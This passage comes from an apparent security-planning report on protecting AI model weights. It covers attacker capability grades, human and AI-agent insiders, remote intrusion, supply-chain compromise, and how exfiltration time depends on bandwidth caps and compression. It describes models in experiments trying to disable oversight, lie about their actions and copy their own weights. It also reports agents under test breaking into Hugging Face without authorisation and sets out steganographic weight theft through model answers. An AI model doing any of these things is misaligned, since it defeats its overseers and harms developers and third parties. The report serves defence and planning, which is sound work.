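Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted agents at the fourth level of their scheme for protecting algorithmic insights. Their main defense is to divide the information so that no single employee can access all of it. This works less well for weights, because an employee who can read the complete file already has everything a thief wants. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize critical operations on the most sensitive models. They leave open whether a private company can vet its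 staff well enough to resist an OC5 operation without government help.

Planners can avoid most of this trouble by recording resources and access separately. An engineer can learn much more from "OC4 resources, with authorised access to read the weights" than from "OC4" or "insider" alone.

### AI tools and the 2024 grades

RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not include finding zero-days, but AI has since become useful for that. In a May conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel.

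*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, concludes that models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may now rival some of the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers. It cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

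These figures are second-hand and measure test performance and speed. They aren't evidence that a small group has used such a model to reach a well-guarded file. OpenAI also reserves its more permissive cyber models for vetted defenders, but a thief who stole the weights of one could ignore that restriction and would be better equipped for the next theft.

RAND's definitions can accommodate much of this change because they compare an operation to what a given number of skilled people could do. If one person with an AI model can do the work of ten experienced professionals, the operation is close to OC3, whoever runs it. OC5 adjusts too, since its experts are defined as years ahead of whatever is public. But the list of typical attackers and the number of attackers in each grade will go out of date, so a planner who still treats every lone hacker as OC2 could be badly wrong.

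AI also improves some abilities more than others. Suppose that a model makes a lone professional as good at finding zero-days as an OC3 group. Their chance of success with that vector rises from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The model may also help them write a persuasive message to an employee, but it does not give them money for a large bribe, legal protection, or a team that can enter a building, so their chance with bribery probably stays below 20 per cent. No single grade describes this person well, because they are an OC3 attacker online and an OC2 attacker everywhere else.

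Under RAND's rule, if amateurs came to have more than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting a zero-day, measures against zero-days would move from security level 2 (SL2) to SL1. A company that still followed the 2024 list of SL1 measures would then no longer be safe from amateurs.

The scores depend on the target as well as the attacker, and defenders can use AI tools too. Sella Nevo, the 2024 RAND study's lead author, notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the share of companies using AI-powered security systems rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. He still expects attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders often have to evaluate, approve and coordinate a new tool before they can use it on critical systems.

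Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced all five grades unchanged in 2026, but collected new feasibility scores for the theft of algorithmic insights. Attacks through the software supply chain scored highly for every grade, including amateurs. In the 2024 table for weights, amateurs had at most a 20 per cent chance of compromising code that a developer uses. The two studies concern different assets, so the difference is not a clean measure of change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high scores to how easily attackers can exploit open-source software, not to AI. RAND does not appear to have published new scores for weights.

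### Which level developers have reached

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 measures, while some laboratories were much further behind. She said that no public source stated this. She is well placed to judge because she is in contact with the laboratories' security staff through her work, but outsiders cannot check what she saw.

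*Closing the AI Security Gap* states that frontier companies were "broadly equivalent" to SL3 by 2026, but it gives no method for this rating. It cites some evidence of more advanced measures, mainly at Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, but it only partly meets RAND's SL4 requirement because it enforces the limit in the network, and RAND calls for enforcement in hardware.

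The two estimates are consistent with a year of progress, but they come from different people with different information, and neither includes the result of a test attack. Both estimates also rely at least partly on which measures a company has adopted, while RAND defines a security level by which attackers it can stop. If AI tools have made criminals more capable since 2024, a company could add measures every year and still be no closer to stopping OC3 attackers.

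Recent lapses at Anthropic are another reason for doubt. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. The month before, Anthropic had mistakenly exposed source code for Claude Code. Neither incident shows that anyone could have copied the model weights. But RAND's SL3 list requires a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and the contractor incident suggests that at least one was not.

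Estimates for the top of the scale differ less. Thiergart said in 2025 that the laboratories were not safe from an attack that a state had made a priority. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against such an attack. He expects that building full-scale facilities that could do both would require tens of billions of dollars and US government involvement.

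## Insider access by staff, contractors and AI agents

An insider starts with something an outside attacker has to obtain, such as a working account, a badge or knowledge of how the alarms work. Planners therefore need to describe each kind of insider by what that person can already access and do. They now need to describe AI agents with staff permissions the same way, although this kind of description fits agents less well.

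### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide for nuclear sites, defines an insider as an individual with authorised access to a facility, its activities or its sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. The definition also covers loyal employees, because it depends on what people could do. The guide uses "insider adversary" for someone who does harm knowingly.

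Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders. Access lets them enter rooms or computer systems, sometimes from home. Authority lets them carry out operations or give orders to other staff. Knowledge of the site helps them get around its protection. One of these can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who has limited access to the plant but can issue a false delivery order. At an AI developer, a manager who cannot open the weights file might still be able to approve sending it to a new server.

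The definition of an insider covers employees as well as suppliers, contractors, emergency crews and inspectors who have occasional access. Former employees count as outsiders because they have lost their access, but they still remember where the copies are and who approves transfers. A planner can account for this by assuming that some outside attackers have a former employee's knowledge.

### Willing, coerced, deceived and planted insiders

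The IAEA sorts insider adversaries by what they are willing to do. A passive insider only passes on information, and would probably stop if they were likely to be identified. An active insider takes part, for example by ignoring an alarm or removing the material, and may or may not be willing to use force. The IAEA expects a non-violent active insider to risk somebody noticing the theft, but not to risk being identified as the thief. A log that ties every transfer to a named person may therefore deter this insider more than an alarm that shows only that a transfer occurred.

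A passive insider never touches the weights, so no limit on transfers will catch them. They might tell a criminal group which server holds the least guarded copy. Scenarios represent this help by giving the outside attacker better knowledge.

How an insider became a threat matters as much as what they do, because it affects which safeguards work and when. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives. If an employee turns against the company three years after being hired, only checks made after hiring could reveal the change. A coerced employee may want to stop, and a company can make that easier by letting staff report blackmail without losing their jobs.

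The IAEA calls a deceived employee an unwitting insider, such as someone who clicks on a malicious link in an email that appears to come from a trusted source. Vetting doesn't help because the employee has no motive to find, so the laboratory has to limit how much harm one mistaken click can do.

A planted insider applies for the job on someone else's behalf. RAND would class this under candidate placement. Checks before hiring offer the best chance of catching them, but their sponsor will have prepared for those checks. They can also wait for promotion to a post with better access, so a rule barring new staff from reading the weights for a year would only delay them.

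### The people around the 50 readers

The scenario for the example laboratory ruled out help from staff. If the planner drops that exclusion, the possible insiders include the 50 people who can read the weights and others who can release the file or help someone else take it. A scenario should state each insider's role, access and time in the job, and whether they can alter logs or approvals. The entries below are invented.

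| Role | Reach | Time in post | Logs and approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, one of the 50 readers | Can read the whole file | Three years | Cannot alter either |
| Storage administrator | Cannot read the file, but can add an account to the list of readers | Five years | Can delete access logs |
| Infrastructure manager | Cannot open the file | Four years | Can approve large transfers |
| Contractor who maintains the customer-facing servers | Can log in to machines that hold the weights in memory | Six months | Cannot alter either |
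| Technician at the cloud provider | Can reach the machines that store one copy | Unknown to the laboratory | Can alter the provider's own logs |
| Product employee | Has an office badge and can use internal search and chat | One year | Cannot alter either |

If 50 people can read the weights and the laboratory also has six such administrators, four managers, ten contractors and 15 technicians, then 85 people could take the weights or help release them, not counting product staff. Reducing the number of readers from 50 to ten would be worthwhile, but it would still leave 45 people who could do so.

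The storage administrator may be more dangerous than any of the readers. The laboratory estimated a 90 per cent chance of stopping a 50-day theft because its monitoring had a 5 per cent chance of detecting the transfer each day. If the thief is an administrator who can delete the records that the monitoring uses, that daily chance could fall close to zero. The laboratory should send its logs to a separate system, run by people who can neither read the weights nor grant access to them. It should also prevent managers from approving their own requests.

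Even a contractor who stays only six months could send out about 1,800 gigabytes at the cap of 10 gigabytes a day, enough for one full copy of the weights and most of another. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor.

Encryption limits what a cloud technician can do with a stored copy of the weights if the laboratory keeps the keys. It helps less once a server loads the weights, because the chips calculate with unencrypted numbers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI chips that can block the host computer's access to their memory. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for this protection, and that manufacturers don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attacks. Until that changes, a scenario for a laboratory that rents its servers has to include the people who run those servers.

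### Theft in small amounts

Insiders can choose when to act and can spread a theft over time. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt theft, in a single act, from protracted theft, in which an insider repeatedly takes amounts of nuclear material too small for the measuring system to detect. The insider may carry each amount out immediately or hide it on site and remove everything later.

Suppose the example laboratory's alarm sounds when an account sends out more than 2 gigabytes in a day. An insider with read access who stays just within that limit needs 250 days to take the coarser 500-gigabyte copy, well within the length of a three-year job. If a second alarm sounds when an account sends out more than 10 gigabytes in any 30 days, the same theft takes 1,500 days, or just over four years.

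The second alarm fails if the reader gathers the pieces in a hidden folder on an internal machine and later carries them out together on a drive. Internal copies don't count as outgoing data, so the laboratory also needs to total what each account reads and copies inside the network.

Slow theft is harder with weights than with nuclear material in one respect. Any amount of stolen plutonium is still plutonium, but a partial weights file won't run as the model, and it can't be completed with pieces of a separately trained one. If a laboratory replaced its model every six months and deleted the old one, a thief who needed 250 days to copy the weights would end up with an incomplete copy. However, many laboratories keep old models, and a thief might settle for one of those.

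### Ding, Li and Alfozan

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the clearest example of an insider with legitimate access to what he took. The Justice Department charged him with taking more than 500 confidential files while covertly working for companies based in China, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. The files described the building blocks of the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. They could help a rival build such a data centre, but they were not model weights. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

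The indictment also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. An insider who cannot edit a log can therefore still falsify it by having someone else create a false entry.

xAI made its allegations against the engineer Xuechen Li in a civil lawsuit in August 2025. It accused him of copying trade secrets about its Grok models before he left for a job at OpenAI. It also alleged that he had deleted his browser history and system logs to hide this. If so, an ordinary engineer had enough control over his own computer to remove some of the evidence, and a planner should not assume that only administrators can alter logs. In September 2025 a judge temporarily restricted his work on generative AI for xAI's competitors, without deciding whether the allegations were true. xAI described the material as trade secrets, which does not establish that it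 included any weights.

Abdulrahman Alfozan's case is borderline under the definition. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the executive conference room where he allegedly hid a recorder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's security staff found the device behind a television on 30 September 2026, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

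Prosecutors believe Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug in an office, wanted to listen to conversations. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with* describes a court memorandum in which prosecutors wrote that meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, strategy and work with governments, and that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* says investigators reported queries in an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN. His lawyer denies any foreign plot.

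Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He was still in custody then, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

If the prosecutors' account is right, Alfozan was an insider under the IAEA's definition even though he had no right to be in that room. His badge got him into the building, and he could use OpenAI's own tools to find out where executives met. A scenario limited to people with authorised access to the target would have excluded him. In the example laboratory, the product employee in the last row of the table could similarly find out who holds the weights and where they work.

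None of the three cases is known to involve weights. Developers may guard weights better than other secrets, or departing staff may find documents and ideas more useful to a new employer. It is unclear from these cases whether either explanation is right, because they include only insiders whom a company noticed and publicly accused, and would omit an employee who copied weights without being noticed.

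The end of a job deserves attention, because Li was moving to a competitor and Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Riyadh for 12 October. A scenario that specifies how long an employee has been in post should therefore also specify how long they have left. A laboratory could withdraw access to the weights as soon as someone resigns, but this would not stop a person who took the files before giving notice.

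### Staff sensitivity levels in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The level depends on the position's access to the most sensitive models and to critical security systems. These levels apply to jobs, unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, which describe the protection of a whole system.

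| Level | What the access agreement requires | Checks on the person |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring | A detailed background form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also accepting two-person approval and giving notice of travel | Also interviews with the person and their referees |
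| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and limits on later employment | Also intensive monitoring of their use of restricted systems |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and sooner if the person moved to a more sensitive role or the company found a concern through monitoring. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor's engineer or a SenL-4 employee, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

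The draft also includes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to combine security, legal and human resources staff in one insider threat programme. The institute notes that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. A company can notice these signs only by watching its staff closely, which raises privacy concerns. Most people who quarrel at work will never steal anything, and a manager who treats every quarrel as a threat could make staff more disgruntled.

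Grading staff by access concentrates effort on the insiders who could do the most damage. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a similar scheme, with light checks for most employees and the strictest for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. But the scheme depends on the company knowing what each employee can reach. A product engineer without access to the weights would probably sit near the bottom of the draft's scale, below the level at which staff must report foreign contacts. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, he tried to record conversations that a level based on his authorised access would not have taken into account.

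### What a private company can learn about its staff

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance. They leave open whether it would be enough, since a company can't search intelligence files or ask a foreign government about an applicant. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

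California law also makes it harder to vet candidates. Just Security explains that an employer who commissions a third-party investigation of a candidate must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with vetting as one kind of assistance the government may give AI companies.

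This would give developers better information, but an employee could lose their job because of evidence they had not seen and could not correct. Mistakes would also harm the developer. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to research that Just Security cites, and many have family, friends or former colleagues in countries that might worry a security officer.

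A ban based on nationality would exclude many honest researchers and miss some insiders, though it would be simpler. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic had to stop its own foreign employees from using them until the department lifted the rule on 30 June. US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, and Alfozan's defense says he has had a green card since 2020. Just Security favors looking at conduct, such as regular travel, financial ties and continuing contacts. These signs are closer to what prosecutors say they found in Alfozan's case, but investigators had his phone, which an employer ordinarily would not have.

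### AI agents with staff permissions

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out a task in many steps. Developers give agents access to code, computing power and research systems because agents could do little useful work without it. The IAEA's definition of an insider excludes agents because it refers to an individual, but an agent that can read the weights is already past the defenses against outsiders.

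The draft SL5 standard describes misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat because they may try to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves. A misaligned model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. A compromised model follows an attacker who has tampered with it or hidden instructions in its input. Self-exfiltration differs from other insider theft because the model steals its own weights.

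Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against hostile states to stop much of this. Version 0.1 has no measures written specifically for misaligned models, but several of its general measures would restrict them. The draft would let models write and run research experiments only in confined environments, outside the protected systems that hold the weights. It would also keep outside data in a separate area until the developer had screened it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably, so an agent that reads outside material may still be vulnerable.

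*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating AI agents as insiders. The memorandum, mainly from the research group Apollo Research, concerns US government agencies, but its argument also applies to developers. It defines insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can cause damage. US definitions generally include unwitting damage, so a model can count as an insider risk without proof that it has intentions. Most of these definitions refer to a person or personnel, however, so insider programmes may overlook AI models.

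The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the evidence on access. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight, lied about what they had done or attempted to copy their own weights. The experimenters designed many of these situations to provoke misbehaviour, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show how models will behave in ordinary use. The results show that such behaviour is possible, which is enough reason to include it in a threat assessment, but they are not enough to estimate how often it will happen.

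Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to give up if they are likely to be identified. An AI agent has no job to lose and cannot go to prison, so there is little reason to expect it to give up for the same reason. On the other hand, a developer can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and switch it off immediately, none of which is possible with an employee.

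AI agents also differ from human insiders in scale. Suppose the example laboratory runs 200 agent sessions a day, and one session in 10,000 includes an unauthorized attempt to move data. The laboratory would see about seven attempts a year. If the attempts come from a flaw in the model, every copy has that flaw, so replacing one agent with another would not help. The laboratory would have to retrain the model or reduce what all the agents can reach.

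### Reporting on internal use

Outsiders know little about how developers use models before release. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before it announced the model in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that the model is safe to use and describe who and what can misuse it.

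Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving AI and human insiders as separate threats, and ask for evidence of means, motive and opportunity for each.

| | Misbehaving AI model | Human insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Tests of the model's abilities, including whether it can reason covertly | How much more harm the internal model makes possible than public models do |
| Motive | Tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and records of past misbehaviour | Vetting procedures and records of security violations |
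| Opportunity | The model's permissions and the monitoring of its actions | The number of people at each level of access and the monitoring of their actions |

Human insiders and AI agents can each sabotage AI research, misuse a model directly or steal its weights. It is useful to treat them separately because the evidence about each is different. A developer can learn something about a model's tendencies by giving it an apparent chance to cheat, though the result means less if the model can recognise the test. Testing employees the same way would damage trust and reveal little about a spy who had prepared for it.

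The two parts would also have different readers. Delaney and colleagues recommend publishing a summary of the evidence on AI misbehaviour but giving the details on human insiders to regulators in confidence, because a list of controls could help an insider avoid them. The same concern applies to some details about agents, since a description of how a developer monitors its models could end up in the next model's training data.

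The legal requirements are less specific. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in nearly identical text, require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but largely let developers decide what to report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more direct about what counts as an insider threat. As Delaney and colleagues point out, signatories must guard against models that commit sabotage or copy out their own weights, so their insider scenarios can't cover only people.

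### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. The incident shows that agents are hard to fit into scenarios written for people.

The agents resembled insiders at OpenAI because the company had given them computers and a task, and they used both in ways it had not authorised. If a developer's agents tried to steal its weights in the same way, they would start inside its network, so firewalls facing the internet would do little to stop them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had meant to confine the agents to a test, and they had less authorised access than most employees.

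To Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers, because they had no authority to enter its private systems. A defender who sees an intruder exploiting a weakness has to respond in the same way whether the intruder is a person or a program. But the scale can differ. A planner who expects ten people may not be ready for hundreds of agents working at once, although many copies of one model have a narrower range of skills than the same number of specialists.

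The argument for calling the agents a tool is that OpenAI was responsible for them. OpenAI chose to run the test, supplied the computing power and could stop the agents, while the agents themselves cannot pay damages or stand trial. The term also fits an agent that an employee orders to copy the weights. It fits the agents in the July attack less well, because OpenAI had not authorised them to break into another company. A scenario that required a human attacker with a hostile aim would not have covered that attack.

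Courts and security planners can therefore answer the question differently. For a scenario, the useful test is what access the agent has to the target organisation's systems and whether a person is directing it. The same agent can be an insider at one company and an outsider at another. Classifying the agent as an insider rather than an outsider changes several entries for the example laboratory.

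| Part | Agent as insider | Agent as outside attacker | Agent as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The laboratory's own research agents | Agents that another organisation runs | One of the 50 readers, using an agent |
| Intent | To finish an assigned task by a forbidden route | The same, or whatever their operator wants | Whatever the reader wants |
| Starting access | The permissions the laboratory gave the agents | The public internet | The reader's account |
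| Main controls | Narrow permissions, monitoring and a way to stop every agent at once | Defenses against intruders, built for many fast attempts | Limits on the reader's account that also bind any agent using it |

The laboratory needs all three versions if it uses agents for research. It should also avoid letting one agent approve another's request to move the weights, because two copies of the same model may share a flaw.

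## Remote cyber intrusion

A scenario for a remote attack by an outsider specifies where the intruder gets in, what privileges they gain, where they can read the weights unencrypted, how they transfer the file out, and how long the defenders take to notice and stop the attack. The file's size slows the transfer and gives the defenders more time, but how much more depends heavily on how far the intruder can compress the file.

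### From the entry point to the weights

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones. Customers and administrators connect through the access zone. The management zone configures and monitors the machines, the storage zone holds data and saved models, and the computing zone runs the models.

The access zone is the most exposed because it has to accept traffic from outside. An intruder might enter it with stolen credentials, through a flaw in a public-facing service, or through a supplier's connection. The intruder's remaining work depends on the entry point. A customer account reaches only the gateway that passes questions to the model, while a reader's account can already open the weights file.

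An intruder who starts further out needs more privileges, and the management zone is a good place to gain them. Each server there has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart, monitor and update the machine remotely. Whoever controls it may be able to alter the firmware, the software that starts the machine before its operating system loads. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A planner therefore shouldn't assume that wiping the server ends an intrusion.

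If the laboratory encrypts its stored copies and guards the keys well, the intruder will look for a server that has already loaded the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting only approved, digitally signed code run on such servers. They point out that an intruder could still chain approved operations together to send data out, and that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this.

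The file can then leave through the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, or covert channels, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The example laboratory's cap covers only its storage systems, so it would not slow a copy that left through a management link or a customer-facing server.

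The time before detection is the hardest entry to fill in. In the laboratory's scenario, a criminal group has 30 days, but IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed hidden in critical US networks for months or years. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the fast networks that connect AI chips also lack points where a defender could inspect traffic. An intruder might therefore gather the whole file inside the cluster before anything crosses a monitored boundary.

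### Supply-chain compromise

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters something before the developer receives it. Guo and Tomlinson distinguish attacks on hardware, software, and data or ready-made models. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a common library for building AI models, with a malicious component named torchtriton. In 2024, the criminal group NullBulge poisoned code repositories on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Hardware is harder to tamper with, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that malicious circuits hidden in AI chips could leak information or corrupt a model.

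A planner could treat this as another entry point. A malicious library on the example laboratory's storage servers would run with whatever privileges the laboratory gave it, so the attacker would skip the early steps of the intrusion. The attacker would still have to get the file out, and the cap and the monitoring would work as before.

That reasoning fails if the altered component is part of the defenses. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The laboratory can therefore rely on its cap only as far as it can trust the device that enforces it. Monitoring is also weaker, because a component that was malicious when it was installed causes no later change in behaviour to detect.

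Some planners therefore give the supply chain its own scenario. Another reason to do so is that responsibility for security extends beyond the developer, which can replace a stolen password in minutes but cannot redesign a chip. IAPS prioritizes weaknesses that several vendors share responsibility for defending. It also recommends moving the manufacture of key components out of China, though it acknowledges that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable.

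The draft SL5 standard requires developers to negotiate security features with chip makers before the design is final, and to test a sample of chips before accepting them. Testing a sample can show that a chip rejects unsigned code, but it may not reveal a backdoor that stays inactive until its maker activates it. The standard also requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on links between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

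"Supply chain" is also too broad to be a single entry in a threat list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scores suggest that amateurs can plant malicious open-source code. Secretly altering a chip, however, probably takes a state. A developer that plans only for criminals could reasonably exclude chip tampering, but not malicious open-source code.

### How long copying takes

Once an intruder can read the weights, the time they need to copy them out is

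T = 8S / (cB)

where T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes, B is the rate in bits per second at which data can leave unnoticed, and c is the number of times smaller the intruder can make the file. The 8 converts bytes to bits. For the example laboratory's 1 terabyte without compression, copying takes about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s, a speed many homes have, and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

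This is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible": nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone.

To turn the formula into a requirement, let D be the time defenders need to notice and stop the theft. Copying has to take longer than D, so B must stay below 8S / (cD). If the laboratory needs 30 days and the intruder doesn't compress the file, the limit is about 3.1 Mbit/s. If the laboratory cannot keep the unnoticed flow below 100 Mbit/s, it has to detect and stop the theft within 22 hours, which could be difficult over a weekend.

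B is the total across all machines and routes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte file, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes eight seconds at 100 Mbit/s. No person could react in time, so only a limit already in place would help. If a leak takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it finishes.

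### The limit in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to keep the weights in isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves, with hardware that caps the data flowing out of each one. The cap has to work even if nobody detects the intruder. The developer sets it according to the size of the model and the attacker it expects, so that theft becomes "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The draft gives no numbers and lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

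If the example laboratory decides that a theft should take at least two years, by which time the model will have lost most of its value, the cap without compression is 1.37 gigabytes a day, or about 127 kbit/s. At 6 kilobytes per answer, this allows roughly 228,000 answers a day, far fewer than the ten million the laboratory sends its customers but perhaps enough for a model that only its own staff use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Larger transfers would require encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

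The draft doesn't set a number for the cap, which is sensible while models differ so much in size, but it means two developers can claim to meet the same requirement with very different caps. The requirement also assumes, as the draft states, that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls.

One such control is to remove routes altogether. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes strictly separated systems connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The model's answers still have to leave the system, so that flow must still be limited. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its fixed software and limited connectivity would not suit most users.

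### What compression does to the calculation

Developers compress models to make them run faster, and they normally need the compressed model to work straight away, whereas a thief can take time to repair it first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed models much further than usual and then briefly trained the damaged copies to restore their abilities.

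In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker is not a physical insider, so they cannot carry the file out on a drive. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker must hide the data inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, and collect it through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues leave out hardware protections and the original break-in, so their results describe only the last part of an intrusion.

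They report that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. The best-supported figure comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it about 14 times, slightly less than the low end of that range, by reducing it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its makers had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

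The evidence for larger models is weaker. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. For a model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. A multiple-choice test also does not show whether a compressed frontier model could still carry out long tasks.

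Even the best-supported figure, 1.15 bits per weight, weakens the example laboratory's position. Its 1-terabyte file shrinks to 72 gigabytes if it stores each weight in 16 bits, or to 144 gigabytes if it already uses 8. Under the cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes about 7 or 14 days. The laboratory had estimated a 90 per cent chance of stopping a 50-day theft. With the same cap and monitoring, the chance falls to 38 per cent for a 14-day theft and 11 per cent for a 7-day theft. The stricter cap, meant to hold for two years, would hold for only 52 or 105 days.

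A planner should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest copy a thief would find useful. That size is uncertain and will probably shrink as compression improves, so the cap needs a margin and regular review.

Other assumptions matter as much. Brown and colleagues apply their own version of the formula to a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. At the top of their range, the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data in each answer. The table gives the resulting times for different kinds of output.

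| What an average user receives each day | Full-size copy | Copy compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding a single image a day speeds up the theft more than compressing the weights 32-fold. If a service also produces video, an intruder could steal even the full-size model in an afternoon. Brown and colleagues suggest placing the language model on separate machines from the systems that generate images and sound, with a low-bandwidth link between them. An intruder on the language model's server could then send out only as much data as text requires.

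The estimate of a successful theft also depends on an assumed 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, which Brown and colleagues describe as highly situational. The compressed copy in the text-only case gets out undetected 83 per cent of the time at that rate, but almost never at the example laboratory's 5 per cent a day. Their model also leaves out the chance that heavier traffic attracts more attention, and the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which defenders might notice.

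### Defenses against compressed and hidden copies

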